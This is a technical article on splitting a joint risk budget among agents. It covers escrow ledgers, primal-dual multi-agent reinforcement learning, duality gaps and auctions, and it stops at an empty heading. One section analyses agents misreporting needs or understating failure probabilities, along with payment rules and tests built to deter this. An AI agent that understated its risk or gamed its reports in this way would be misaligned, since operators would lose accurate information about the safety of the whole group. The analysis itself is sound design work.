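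The pairwise method also can't correct a total that starts out too high, because it preserves the excess. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Constraint-coupled Resource Allocation*, designed an algorithm that stays within the limit from a safe start and returns to it after a disturbance. It aims for a target slightly below the limit, and the distance from this target shrinks by a fixed fraction each round. Suppose the target is 0.99%, the limit is 1%, and a fault pushes the total to 2%. If the distance shrinks by a fifth each round, the total is back within the limit after 21 rounds. A larger buffer between the target and the limit speeds up recovery but leaves the final split further from the best one. The algorithm can reduce that loss by shrinking the buffer over time, but it then recovers more slowly from later faults. If the agents are already acting on their shares, recovery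 can't undo the risk they took during those 21 rounds.

Liu and colleagues warn that sending gradients, which show how an agent's cost responds to changes in its decisions, can leak private information. Their own method uses local prices, which measure what each agent would gain from a looser limit. For a single risk budget, an agent's local price is its marginal benefit b_i, the same number that Doostmohammadian and Pequito's agents would exchange, so the gain in privacy is small. The guarantees of all three methods depend on convex costs, so agents choosing between separate routes could stay within the budget but might never reach the best split.

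### Delayed messages and lost agents

A coordinator that reuses old replies when new ones are late can exceed the risk budget without noticing. Suppose it lowers the price from 1,250 to 950 and agent 1's reply is late. If the coordinator counts agent 1's old demand of 0.48%, the total appears to be 0.90%. But agent 1's demand at the new price is 0.63%, which brings the total to 1.05% and puts it over budget. The coordinator can prevent this by confirming each share as a number, so that agent 1 may use only 0.48% until it hears otherwise. A late reply then makes the division less efficient but doesn't compromise safety.

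An agent that loses contact may still be acting. If agent 1 loses contact while holding 0.6%, and the coordinator gives that share to the others, the group's total can reach 1.6%. One remedy is to give each share an expiry time, when the agent has to stop or switch to its safest plan. The coordinator waits until that time has passed, with an allowance for clock errors, before reusing what is left. It can't reuse risk that the agent may already have taken or that the agent needs to shut down safely, such as the risk of landing an aircraft.

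### Double spending and escrow

A shared ledger has a similar problem when the network splits. Suppose two sites each keep a copy of the ledger, and 0.4% of the budget is left when the connection between them fails. If both keep approving actions against their own copies, the group can spend 0.8%. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler write that a budget that agents can spend twice "provides telemetry rather than control". They conclude that a hard limit across several computers requires coordination before any action that would break it. Their study doesn't show that such a ledger stays available during a split. If only one side may continue spending, the other has to stop, even if its next action would have been harmless.

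Escrow avoids much of this coordination by giving each site part of the budget in advance, to spend without asking anyone. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler trace their cycle of reserving, confirming and cancelling to O'Neil's 1986 work on escrow in databases. Total spending cannot exceed S as long as the amounts already spent, the balances at the sites and any transfers in transit sum to no more than S. A site that sends budget to another subtracts it first, and the receiver adds each numbered transfer only once. If a message is lost, the budget it carried becomes unusable, but it cannot be spent twice.

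*Concordat* (2026), a system for running language-model agents, applies the same rule to budgets of tokens, tool calls and dollars. When one agent hands work to a new agent, the new agent's allowance comes out of the first agent's. Version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts, so an agent with $10 could hand over −$5 and end up with $15. The developers fixed the bug in the next version. A risk ledger that accepted negative shares would have the same fault, so it has to check for them in every transfer.

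Escrow also reduces the number of messages. If each top-up covers five actions, an agent needs two top-ups to take ten actions. Each top-up requires a request and a reply, so 100 agents exchange 400 messages instead of 3,000.

The drawback of escrow is that it can leave part of the budget unused. Suppose ten sites hold 0.1% each and every action uses 0.04%. A single shared budget would allow 25 actions, but each site can take only two, or 20 in all, and has 0.02% left over. The leftover at each site is always less than the risk of one action, so it matters little when each action's risk is small. Uneven demand can waste far more. If all the work arises at one site during a network split, that site still has to stop after two actions, while the other nine sites hold 0.9% unused. The operator can hold back part of the budget to top up busy sites, but during a split only the sites still connected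 to that reserve can draw on it.

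## How do learning agents keep to a shared limit?

Fixed shares, prices and ledgers all require an estimate of how risky each plan is. Three robots pushing a heavy load past an obstacle may have no formula for that risk. They can instead use reinforcement learning, practising thousands of times in a simulator and adjusting their behaviour to the results. The simulator gives them a reward for doing the job and a separate cost for causing harm. The operator wants to maximise the reward while keeping the average cost under a joint limit.

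### A game with one cost limit

The usual model is a constrained Markov game. At each step the system is in some state, such as the positions and speeds of all the robots. Each agent observes part of that state and picks an action according to its policy, a rule that gives a probability to every available action. The actions of all the agents together determine the reward r, the cost c and the chances of each possible next state. Over an episode, which is one run from start to finish, the team collects on average

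J_R = E[r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + …] and J_C = E[c_0 + γc_1 + γ²c_2 + …].

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and gives later steps less weight. The agents try to maximise J_R while keeping J_C ≤ S, where S now limits an average cost. In some versions each agent has its own reward, but the cost limit still covers all the agents.

An agent's share is whatever part of the cost its learned behaviour causes, since the model contains no shares δ_i. That part is hard to determine when agents carrying a load together hit a wall with it.

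### Learning with a price

Most algorithms turn the limit into a price on cost, much as a coordinator does in planning, but with practice episodes in place of the agents' own calculations. They work with the quantity

J_R − p(J_C − S)

and alternate between two steps:

1. With p fixed, the agents improve their policies on reward minus p times cost.
2. With the policies fixed, the trainer measures the average cost over recent episodes and changes the price to max(0, p + η(J_C − S)), where η sets the size of the step.

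The second step adjusts the price in proportion to the gap between measured cost and the limit, just as tâtonnement adjusts it in proportion to the gap between demand and supply. Researchers call the whole loop primal-dual learning, after the policies (the primal variables) and the price (the dual variable). Suppose the limit is 25 penalty points per episode, the team averages 40, and η is 0.01. The price then rises by 0.15, say from 0.50 to 0.65. A shortcut that earns 6 points of reward and adds 10 penalty points was worth 1 at the old price but is worth −0.5 at the new one, so the agents learn to avoid it.

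The changing price p makes learning harder. An agent judges its actions with a critic, which is a learned estimate of future reward and cost. If the critic learns only reward minus cost at the current price, its estimate goes out of date whenever p changes. *Interpreting Primal-Dual Algorithms for Constrained Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Tabas, Zamzam and Zhang, 2022) proposes learning reward and cost separately and combining them at the current price. The shortcut's estimates of 6 and 10 then stay correct when p changes. In the paper's simulations, agents with such a critic had safer policies throughout training.

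In 2021, Gu and colleagues published MAPPO-Lagrangian and MACPO, two algorithms that researchers still compare new ones against. MAPPO-Lagrangian adds the price to MAPPO, a popular learning method that discourages large policy changes in one update. MACPO updates the agents one after another, without a running price. Each agent accounts for the changes made before its turn and looks for the change it expects to increase reward most while keeping the estimated team cost within the limit and its new policy close to the old one. If it finds no such change, it takes a step aimed only at lowering the cost. In theory, this sequence keeps the cost within stated bounds, but Zheng and colleagues caution that sampling errors and approximations remove the guarantee when the policies are neural networks.

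### Training together, acting apart

During training, a central simulator can give every agent's critic the whole state, the total cost and the price. After training, each agent acts only on its own observations. This arrangement, called centralised training with decentralised execution, suits agents that can't communicate while operating. Tabas and colleagues have in mind the energy systems of separate buildings on one power network, where privacy concerns and missing communication links rule out constant messages.

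The price is used only during training in the simulator. Afterwards, only the agents' learned policies reflect the joint budget, and these policies do not adjust if the operator lowers S, adds an agent or sends the team somewhere that differs from the simulator. A price search can find new shares within minutes, whereas learned policies need retraining and another round of tests.

Some versions do without the central trainer. Each agent keeps its own estimate of p, raises or lowers it according to the cost it measures, and averages it with its neighbours' estimates. Suppose three agents stand in a line and may together cause an average cost of 0.9, so each compares its own cost with 0.3. All start with a price of 0.50. Agent 1 causes 0.6 and the others 0.3 each, so with η = 1, agent 1 raises its estimate to 0.80 and the others leave theirs alone. If an end agent gives its neighbour's estimate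 a weight of one third and the middle agent weights all three equally, the estimates develop like this:

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before averaging | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After one exchange | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| After two exchanges | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.53 |

The mean stays at 0.60, and further exchanges bring all three estimates towards it. Until then, agent 3 gives too little weight to risk because the other agents' information hasn't fully reached it. This does no harm in a simulator, but agents that learn during real operation could exceed the limit in the meantime. The method also requires each agent to measure its own contribution to the team's risk, or to estimate the team's risk from its neighbours' messages.

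The proofs for this kind of learning are weaker than those for the Lagrange multiplier searches used in planning. Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024), in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that earlier analyses showed only that the learning settles at a stationary point, where small changes to the policies no longer help, though a better policy may exist.

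### Who should pay for a shared violation?

When a shared load hits an obstacle, MAPPO-Lagrangian gives every agent the same cost signal. Suppose one robot should have steered while the other two were right to keep pushing. The common penalty discourages all three, and the team may learn to stand still. SafeDiSTL, the method of Zheng and colleagues, divides the cost among the agents during training. (The responsibility allocations for collision avoidance divide duties among agents already at work.)

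SafeDiSTL starts from a requirement written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about behaviour over time, such as "the load always stays at least 2 centimetres clear of every obstacle". Each episode has a robustness, which is the smallest margin by which the team met the requirement, or minus the depth of the worst violation if it didn't. The episode's cost is the depth of that worst violation. The method adds to the cost during the episode, whenever the violation becomes deeper than at any earlier step. If the load is 1, 3, 2 and 4 centimetres too close at four successive steps, the method adds 1, 2, 0 and 1, which total 4, the depth of the worst violation.

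The method then splits each instalment among the agents according to how strongly the robustness of the whole episode would respond to a small change in each agent's action at that step, including effects that appear only later. If these sensitivities are in the ratio 6 : 3 : 1, an instalment of 2 centimetres becomes individual costs of 3.6, 1.8 and 0.6 centimetres. Their average is 2, so the split preserves the team's cost. A poor split can lead the wrong agent to change its behaviour, but the price still responds to violations because it depends on the original, undivided cost.

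Zheng and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks, with six training runs for each algorithm:

- **Transport.** Three agents push a package to a goal past one, two or three obstacles.
- **Navigation.** Four agents pass through two barriers without losing radio contact with each other.
- **Traffic.** Six districts control how many cars they send through a shared centre, which jams above about 8,786 vehicles.

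For the first two tasks, the table shows the percentage of episodes in which the team reached the goal without a violation. For traffic, it shows the number of completed trips as a percentage of the number completed under plain MAPPO, which ignores the cost.

| Task | SafeDiSTL | MAPPO-Lagrangian | MACPO | MAPPO (no limit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport, one obstacle | 35.6% | 7.0% | 0% | 8.8% |
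| Transport, two obstacles | 16.2% | 4.5% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Transport, three obstacles | 3.5% | 2.2% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Navigation | 43.9% | 32.8% | 4.4% | 0.8% |
| Traffic | 71.4% | 42.5% | 47.6% | 100% |

The method succeeded safely 1.6 to 5.1 times as often as MAPPO-Lagrangian in transport and 11.1 percentage points more often in navigation. In traffic, it completed 50% more trips than MACPO and 68% more than MAPPO-Lagrangian, and all three kept the centre below its limit almost all the time.

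The split explains only part of this. Zheng and colleagues also tested versions that penalised every agent equally. In transport with one obstacle, these versions succeeded safely in at most 5.6% of episodes, mainly because the package rarely reached the goal, which is consistent with equal penalties discouraging all three robots. In traffic, however, equal penalties combined with the same running-maximum cost completed 78.6% as many trips as unconstrained agents, compared with 71.4% for SafeDiSTL, and also kept the centre clear almost all the time. The gain over the older algorithms in traffic therefore probably comes from how the method measures cost or how it updates the penalty weight. The update certainly matters, because when the researchers changed only that part of the equal-penalty version, the agents ignored the limit and the centre was jammed as often as it was with no limit.

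None of these policies comes close to meeting a safety budget of 0.1%. With one obstacle, SafeDiSTL broke the clearance rule in 18% of episodes. With three, it broke the rule in 83%, slightly more often than MAPPO-Lagrangian. The results compare training methods on hard tasks, but an operator couldn't deploy any of these teams where a single violation would lose the mission.

The method also needs a simulator it can differentiate through (differentiable dynamics), but derivatives are hard to obtain when objects touch and forces change abruptly. Zheng and colleagues suggest estimating them by rerunning the simulation with slightly altered actions. In the transport task, with three agents, two numbers per action and 500 steps, that could take up to 3,000 extra runs per episode. A sensitivity also measures the strength of an agent's influence but ignores its direction, so a robot that was pulling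 the load away from the obstacle can receive the same charge as one that was pushing it toward the obstacle.

### Does the limit cover an average or a probability?

Even when primal-dual learning works perfectly, it enforces a limit only on what the cost function measures. Tabas and colleagues examine a common choice in which the cost is the constraint function itself, which is positive when the system is outside its safe region and negative when it is inside. Safe moments can then offset unsafe ones. If a vehicle is 10 metres inside the boundary nine times out of ten and 50 metres outside it the tenth time, its average cost is −4 metres, so it meets the limit. Counting safe moments as zero prevents this offsetting, but the limit still applies to the average distance outside the boundary.

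Discounting weakens the guarantee further. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a violation at step 500 counts about 1/150 as much as the same violation at the start. Tabas and colleagues describe the usual limit as a near-term average that does not correspond to any established measure of risk.

Tabas and colleagues fix this by replacing the depth of the violation with an indicator. The trainer charges 1 at each step where the violation exceeds a chosen tolerance and 0 otherwise, and sets the limit at δ. The discounted share of time in violation is then at most δ on average. In a simulation with two agents whose targets lay outside the safe region, the researchers set δ at 10%, and the agents reached a safe policy faster with the indicator than with the ordinary penalty. With several constraints, the indicator has to switch on when any one of them fails. Their formula for the joint case switches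 on only when all of them fail at once, so it limits a smaller probability.

A limit on time in violation is still not a limit on mission failure. Suppose missions last 1,000 steps, there is no discounting, and violations are allowed 0.1% of the time. The limit would be met if one mission in a thousand were in violation from beginning to end, a failure rate of 0.1%, but also if every mission had exactly one step in violation, a failure rate of 100%.

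The trainer can limit the probability that a mission fails by recording 1 at the first violation, ending the episode there, and not discounting. Each mission's total is then 1 if it fails and 0 otherwise, so S again limits the probability of failure. SafeDiSTL's running maximum would do the same if each step recorded only whether a violation occurred, not its depth.

A penalty based on observed failures is hard to learn from when failures are rare. At a true failure rate of 0.1%, a batch of 1,000 episodes contains one failure on average, but 37% of batches contain none. The penalty falls after each batch without a failure, even though the team is already at its risk limit. The operator also has to test the final policies separately, because the penalty only reflects earlier versions of them. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.1% takes about 3,000 episodes without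 a failure.

When the size of a violation matters more than its frequency, Tabas and colleagues limit the conditional value at risk, which is the average over the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10%. The trainer penalizes only the part of each violation above a threshold α. If that excess averages at most δ, the worst 10% of outcomes average at most α + δ/0.1. For example, with a threshold of 2 metres and an average excess of 0.1 metres, the worst 10% average at most 3 metres. In the simulation, the ordinary penalty made the agents more cautious than this limit required, which reduced their reward.

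### When no price leads to the best policy

A deeper problem appears when agents have to choose at random. Suppose two agents each choose between A and B, and the expected cost may be at most 1/2. If both choose A, the team earns a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1. If both choose B, the reward and cost are both 0. If they choose differently, the reward is −1 and the cost is 0.

If the agents can see the same coin flip, they both choose A on heads and B on tails. They never mismatch, and they earn 0.5 at a cost of exactly 1/2.

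Now suppose that each agent has only a private coin. Let x and y be their probabilities of choosing A. The expected reward is

xy − x(1 − y) − y(1 − x) = 3xy − x − y,

and the expected cost is xy. For any given cost, the sum x + y is smallest when x = y, so the agents should use the same probability. With a cost of c, the best reward is then 3c − 2√c. On the range from 0 to 1/2 this is highest at c = 1/2, where it is 1.5 − √2, or about 0.086. Each agent chooses A with probability 0.707.

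| Behaviour | Both A | Both B | Mismatch | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| Always B | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Shared coin | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Best private coins | 50% | 8.6% | 41.4% | 0.086 | 0.5 |

No price on cost leads the agents to the private mix in the last row. At a price p, both choosing A is worth 1 − p and both choosing B is worth 0. Below a price of 1 the agents prefer A, which breaks the limit, and above it they prefer B, which earns nothing. The private mix is worth 0.086 − 0.5p, which is at least 0.414 less than the better of the two pure choices at every price. This 0.414 is the duality gap, the difference between the 0.5 that appears achievable at the best price and the 0.086 that independent agents can actually achieve. A gap of zero is called strong duality.

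In primal-dual learning, the problem appears as a cycle. With η = 0.4 and a starting price of 0, both agents choose A and the price rises by 0.2 a round. Once the price passes 1, they switch to B, the price falls, and they switch back to A. A single agent facing the same rewards would cycle too, but it could save both policies and toss a coin to choose between them before each episode. If two agents each toss their own coin, their choices differ half the time and they earn −0.25, which is worse than always choosing B.

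Chen and colleagues prove that the problem is general. They describe behaviour by how often the team takes each combination of actions in each state. Reward and risk are weighted sums of these frequencies. For a single agent, any blend of two possible sets of frequencies is also possible, and this convexity closes the gap. Convexity fails for independent agents because two agents who randomize separately cannot both choose A half the time and both choose B the other half. The difficulty arises only when there is a safety limit. Without one, at least one best policy involves no randomness, so independent agents can follow it. Replacing the limit with a penalty on risk therefore also leads to fixed plans.

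Chen and colleagues tested primal-dual learning on their own example, in which agents earn a reward for matching and must match on each of two options at least one-sixteenth of the time. Agents that coordinate using a shared coin earn a total reward of 2, while independent agents earn at most 1.25. During learning, the agents alternated between always choosing the first option and always choosing the second, each time breaking the minimum for the other option.

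Alatur, Ramponi and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, show that strong duality can also fail in potential games, a wider class of problems, and that learning with a price can return an unsafe policy there too. In a potential game, agents may have different rewards, but a single function tracks what any agent gains by changing its own policy. Drivers who each want the fastest route can form such a game.

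How much agents lose by choosing independently depends on the limit. In the two-agent example, independent agents can't do better than always choosing B at any limit below 4/9, while agents that share a coin still earn as much as the limit allows. The gap shrinks to about 0.1 at a limit of 0.9 and disappears at 1, where both agents can simply choose A.

### Can the agents share a coin?

Two other papers claim that strong duality holds for teams. *Learning Nash Equilibrium of Markov Potential Games with a Shared Constraint*, by Feng, Dorothy and Fu, assumes that each agent can always bring the team safely below the limit, whatever the others do. The two-agent example meets this condition, because either agent can reduce the cost to zero by choosing B, but it still has a duality gap. (The paper's model doesn't allow negative rewards, but adding 1 to every reward in the example fixes this without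 changing the result.) The proof treats the set of possible joint behaviours as convex, which is true only if the agents can coordinate their random choices. The paper's algorithm includes such coordination, because it ends by drawing one training round at random and all the agents have to use their policies from that round.

The conflict is sharper in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (Khan and Subramanian, 2023), which states explicitly that the agents randomise without a common source. A POMDP is a decision problem in which agents see only part of the state. But the paper also lets policies change over time, and a fixed schedule of actions can sometimes replace shared randomness. Suppose the two agents play the same game repeatedly with a discount factor of 0.5, so that the first round carries half the total weight. If both choose A in that round and B in every later round,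 they reach a reward of 0.5 without randomising. For every discount factor of 0.5 or more, there is a schedule that works.

The timetable fails when the discount factor is below 0.5. At 0.4, the first round carries 60% of the weight, so the agents would already break the limit if both chose A in that round. If both choose B, they can earn at most 0.4 from later rounds, and any other choice risks a mismatch. The gap therefore remains, although the theorem covers every discount factor between 0 and 1. The weak point again seems to be that the proof uses mixtures in which each agent draws its policy independently, and a blend of two such mixtures usually lacks that independence.

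*On Equivalence Between Decentralized Policy-Profile Mixtures and Behavioral Coordination Policies* (2025) distinguishes between policies drawn independently and policies drawn jointly, for the same type of model. Agents that first draw whole policies independently can achieve only what they could by randomising independently as they go. If they draw the policies jointly and the number of possible observations is finite, they can achieve the same results as a coordinator that gives each agent a rule for acting on its private information.

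The results differ because the agents' sources of randomness differ. Agents with a common coin act as one agent for this purpose, so the single-agent theorem applies. Agents with private coins may face a gap, though a long enough horizon can let them alternate by the clock. An operator can often supply a common coin easily by loading the same list of random numbers into every agent before the mission. The agents then need synchronised clocks to read the same entry, but they don't need to exchange messages. As with alternating between routes, though, the coin keeps only the average within the limit.

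### Learning without a price

If the agents can't share a coin, they can search directly for a good independent policy. Chen and colleagues propose a method that checks the limits in every round. If the team breaks a limit by more than a set tolerance, all the agents work on meeting that limit. Otherwise, they work on increasing the reward. In the matching example, the agents came close to the best independent policy from five starting points, and their policies met both limits after about 2,500 rounds.

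Learning without a price fails in another example, where the agents earn a reward only when both choose the first option and must agree at least 90% of the time. Primal-dual learning takes a single round to find the solution, which is for both agents to always choose the first option. But suppose the agents learn without a price, and one starts by choosing the first option 80% of the time and the other 20%. Each adapts to the other at the same speed until both choose at random, and they never agree more than half the time. Chen and colleagues conclude that neither method is better in general.

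Alatur and colleagues have the agents change their policies one at a time, starting from a joint policy that respects the limit. At each step, every agent works out its own best change assuming the others keep their policies fixed, and only the agent with the largest improvement makes its change. The search stops when no agent can gain more than a small amount on its own without breaking the limit, so the result is an approximate Nash equilibrium. Every joint policy along the way is safe on average. When there is only one limit, a safe starting policy is easy to find because the agents can first minimise the quantity it limits and ignore the reward.

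The outcome depends on that starting point. In the two-agent game, if both agents begin by choosing B, they stay there, since neither can gain by switching alone. If each begins by choosing A 60% of the time, the first agent to move raises its rate to 83%. This uses up the rest of the cost limit, so the other agent can't move and the pair stops at a reward of 0.067.

Staying within the limit while learning also takes more practice. If agents can try out any situation in a simulator, the number of trials in Alatur and colleagues' bound grows with H⁸/ε³, where H is the number of steps in an episode and ε is the possible gain the agents may miss. If they have to respect the limit while they explore, the number grows with H¹⁰/ε⁵. For ten steps and ε = 0.1, the second expression is 10,000 times the first.

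## What happens when agents game their share?

Planners, coordinators and auctioneers depend on what the agents tell them, and an agent can sometimes gain by misleading them. It can exaggerate its need for risk, understate its own probability of failure, hold back its demand to push down the price, or change how its risk is calculated. Exaggerated needs and manipulated prices lead to a poor split, but the shares still add up to S. False risk figures are more dangerous, because the group can exceed its budget while every agent appears to keep to its share.

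Agents that serve a single operator and care only about the total cost have no reason to game their share. Ono and Williams assume honest agents that take the price as given. The problem arises when the agents have different owners, or when training rewarded each agent only for its own results.

### Exaggerating the need for risk

Suppose a central planner asks the three agents for their a_i and divides the 1% budget in proportion to their answers, without charging them for their shares. Honest answers of 6, 3 and 1 give shares of 0.6%, 0.3% and 0.1%. If agent 3 reports 5 instead of 1, the answers add up to 14 and the shares become 0.43%, 0.21% and 0.36%. Agent 3's cost falls by 1.27. The other two agents each lose two-sevenths of their shares, and their combined cost rises by 3.03. The total cost therefore rises by 1.76, which cancels most of the 2.0 that the planner saved by moving away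 from equal shares.

The other agents can exaggerate too. A higher report always brings a larger share, so no agent has a reason to stop. If the planner caps reports at 10, all three agents report 10 and each receives a third of the budget. The operator could have set this equal split in advance, without any reporting or optimising.

### Pushing down the price

Charging for risk removes the incentive to exaggerate. At a price of p per unit of risk, a share of a_i/p costs agent i a total of a_i, so every agent in this example pays the number it reports. If agent 3 reported 5 instead of 1, it would pay 4 more to save 1.27.

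But the charge gives a large agent a reason to ask for less than it wants, because its own demand raises the price. If agent 1 reports r while the others are honest, the reports add up to r + 4. Agent 1's cost, including its payment and leaving out a constant, is

−6 ln(r/(r + 4)) + r.

This is lowest when r² + 4r = 24, which gives r = 3.29 instead of 6. The price drops from 1,000 to 729. Agent 1 receives 0.45% instead of 0.6%, which raises its own cost by 1.71, but it pays 2.71 less. The others now hold some of the risk budget that Agent 1 could put to better use.

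If all three agents play this game, they reach a point where none can gain by changing its report alone:

| Behaviour | Reports | Shares | Total cost above the best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 6, 3, 1 | 0.60%, 0.30%, 0.10% | 0 |
| Agent 3 exaggerates, no charge | 6, 3, 5 | 0.43%, 0.21%, 0.36% | 1.76 |
| Only agent 1 holds back | 3.29, 3, 1 | 0.45%, 0.41%, 0.14% | 0.44 |
| All three hold back | 2.94, 1.97, 0.85 | 0.51%, 0.34%, 0.15% | 0.19 |
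| Equal shares | none needed | 0.33% each | 2.01 |

The split is better when all the agents underreport than when only agent 1 does, because the shares depend on the ratios between the reports, and those ratios change less when all the reports fall.

*Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game* (Johari and Tsitsiklis, 2004) analyses the same game for users of a network link. Each user offers a payment and receives capacity in proportion to it. When users anticipate their effect on the price, each behaves as if its marginal benefit were multiplied by 1 minus the fraction of the capacity it holds. A user with half the capacity therefore acts as if extra capacity were worth half its true value, while one with 1% hardly distorts its demand.

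Johari and Tsitsiklis prove that the users lose at most 25% of the highest possible total benefit. In the worst case, one user gains 1 per unit of capacity, and very many small users each gain 1/2 per unit. With one unit to divide, the best plan gives it all to the first user, for a total benefit of 1. But in the game, the first user stops at half the capacity, where its apparent marginal benefit has fallen to 1/2, matching the small users' marginal benefit. The total is then 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. The same limit holds when users bid for several resources at once, which would cover an operator with separate budgets for lost aircraft and for harm to bystanders.

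The 25% limit assumes that returns diminish and that a user with no capacity gets a benefit of at least zero. The three-agent example breaks the second condition, since an agent's cost grows without limit as its share approaches zero. The loss in that example is small, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will be. Real agents can break the condition too, if having no risk allowance leaves them much worse off than not taking part.

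### Charging agents for the harm they do to others

A different payment rule, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule, makes honest reporting the best strategy even for a large agent. Each agent pays the amount its presence adds to the others' costs. To find agent 1's payment, the planner first divides the budget without it, which gives agents 2 and 3 shares of 0.75% and 0.25%. With agent 1 present, their shares fall to 0.3% and 0.1% and their combined costs rise by 3.67, so agent 1 pays 3.67.

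Agent 3 pays 0.95 if it is honest. If it reports 5, its payment rises by 3.03, which equals the harm it does to the other two, while its own cost falls by only 1.27. The rule works because an agent's own cost plus its payment equals the cost of the whole group, minus an amount that the agent can't influence. The agent therefore does best by reporting truthfully, so that the planner can minimise the group's cost. The planner has to solve the problem again without each agent in turn, so 100 agents require 101 optimisations.

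### Understating the probability of failure

A VCG payment deals with false claims about need, but the planner still has to know how much risk each agent takes. Suppose the joint budget is 1%, and agent 1's plan has a 0.6% chance of failure but the agent reports 0.15%. The planner then leaves 0.85% for the other agents. If they use all of it, the actual failure probabilities add up to 1.45%, although the reported ones add up to 1%.

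Gautier, Lacerda and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Unit Auctions for Allocating Chance-Constrained Resources*, designed an auction that asks for these probabilities and tries to make lying about them expensive. In their example, robots share the power from a solar panel that produces L units a day, and the joint budget S limits the probability that they use more than L in total. Each robot submits a list of bids, and each bid has three parts:

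- the number of units k_i that the robot wants;
- the value b_i of the plan it would carry out with them;
- the probability ε_i that it would use more than k_i after all.

To prepare its bids, a robot considers each possible number of units and finds the plans that offer the best trade-offs between reward and the chance of an overrun. The auctioneer sees the bids but not the plans. It accepts at most one bid from each robot and maximises the total value under two limits:

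k_1 + … + k_N ≤ L

log(1 − ε_1) + … + log(1 − ε_N) ≥ log(1 − S).

The second limit assumes that overruns are independent, so the probability that no robot overruns is the product of the terms 1 − ε_i. This product must be at least 1 − S. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which standard solvers handle much more easily. The limit is cautious because one robot's overrun does no harm if the others leave enough power unused.

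Suppose that two robots share 10 units, S is 5%, and each robot has a bold plan and a cautious plan that both need 5 units:

| Plan | Value | True chance of an overrun |
|---|---|---|
| Robot A, bold | 48 | 4% |
| Robot A, cautious | 41 | 1% |
| Robot B, bold | 46 | 3% |
| Robot B, cautious | 40 | 0.5% |

Two bold plans would have a 6.9% chance of at least one overrun, which is too high. The auctioneer therefore accepts A's bold plan and B's cautious one, for a value of 88 and a risk of 4.5%. But if B claims its bold plan has only a 0.5% chance of an overrun, the auctioneer accepts both bold plans, which raises B's value by 6 and the true risk to 6.9%.

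Assuming independence does little harm in this auction. With S = 5%, the second limit caps the sum of the reported probabilities at −ln(0.95), or 5.13%. If each report is true, the joint risk can't exceed that sum, by the union bound, however closely the overruns are linked. A false report can do far more damage, as robot B's does here.

To discourage such reports, the auctioneer charges only robots that overrun. Let V be the price that a robot would pay in an ordinary VCG auction of the units. A robot that stays within its k_i pays nothing, and one that exceeds it pays V/ε_i. With a true overrun probability of q_i, the robot expects to pay

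q_i × V/ε_i.

A robot that truthfully reports a 4% chance of an overrun pays 25V if it overruns, so its expected payment is V. If it reports 1% instead, the charge rises to 100V. It still overruns 4% of the time, so its expected payment is 4V.

This calculation treats V as fixed, which is reasonable if V depends only on the units. But a robot that uses up most of the risk budget can also leave too little for the others' riskier plans, and a price for units alone omits that harm. If the auctioneer includes that harm in V, understating ε_i lowers V. In the simplest case, V is proportional to ε_i, so reporting 1% instead of 4% cuts V by three-quarters. The robot then expects to pay the same as if it had been honest, so lying no longer carries a penalty.

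### Overstating the probability of failure

A robot can also lower its expected payment by claiming to be riskier than it is. If its true probability is 1% and it reports 4%, it owes 25V in one auction out of a hundred, an expected payment of V/4. The false report takes up more of the risk budget, so the robot may lose the auction, but if it knows the others' bids, it can work out whether it would still win. Overstating the risk doesn't endanger the group, but it can block other robots' useful plans.

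In her thesis, *Resource Allocation for Constrained Multi-Agent Systems*, Gautier (2023) adds a statistical test to catch this. Over a series of auctions, let μ be the sum of a robot's reported probabilities, which is the number of overruns it should have had, and let e be the number it did have. If e is less than μ, the auctioneer imposes an extra fee when

exp(−μ(1 − e/μ)²/2) < γ,

where γ is a small number such as 5%. The left-hand side is an upper bound on the probability that an honest robot would have had so few overruns.

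The test takes 150 auctions to reach this level for a robot that reports 4% every time and never overruns. An exact calculation would need only 74, so the formula is lenient. If the robot instead overruns at a true rate of 1%, the test takes about 270 auctions. Gautier acknowledges that the method doesn't suit one-off auctions and can punish an honest robot that was just lucky.

The thesis treats 1 − γ as the probability that the robot is lying, but the test doesn't establish that. Suppose 10 of 1,000 robots lie, and the test catches them all. With γ = 5%, it could also flag up to 50 of the 990 honest robots, and most of the flagged robots would then be honest.

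### How well does the auction divide a resource?

In their experiments, Gautier and colleagues measured how well the auction divides a resource when bids are accurate. The argument for the auction's payments is based on proofs.

In the first test, Maze, robots crossed a grid representing the surface of Mars to reach tasks. A normal move used no power but went where the robot intended only 40% of the time. A safe move used one unit and worked 95% of the time. The robots had enough power to make a quarter of their moves safely, and S was 5%. The auction's competitors were:

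- **A joint planner**, which found the best solution but ran past the time limit of 500 seconds with more than two robots.
- **A planner that limited only average use.** It earned the highest rewards, but its robots exceeded the power limit in 25% to 50% of cases.
- **Column generation**, which plans for average use with an artificially lowered limit, so that the robots rarely exceed the real one. With two robots, the lowered limit was at most a tenth of the available power. A slower, dynamic version used simulations to relax it.

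The auction earned at least as much as both versions of column generation, even with many robots. A case in Gautier's thesis, with four robots and 14 units of power, shows why. The auctioneer gave seven units each to two robots and none to the others, one of which had its best tasks at the far end of the grid. Column generation lowered the limit to zero, so every robot had to rely on unsafe moves. The planner for average use exceeded the 14 units about half the time.

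In the second test, an advertiser divided a budget among up to 1,000 potential customers, each represented by a separate agent. Dynamic column generation performed best, though it took much longer. With 1,000 agents and large budgets, the auction also did worse than ordinary column generation. In a large group, high and low spending largely cancel out, so the total stays close to its average and column generation needs only a small safety margin. The auction doesn't benefit from this, because it limits the chance that even one agent overruns. Gautier and colleagues attribute the auction's weaker result to two other limits: each agent had to commit to one fixed plan instead of choosing at random between two, and the agents, to save time, bid only for multiples of ten units, which left part of the budget unused.

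### When the penalty can't work

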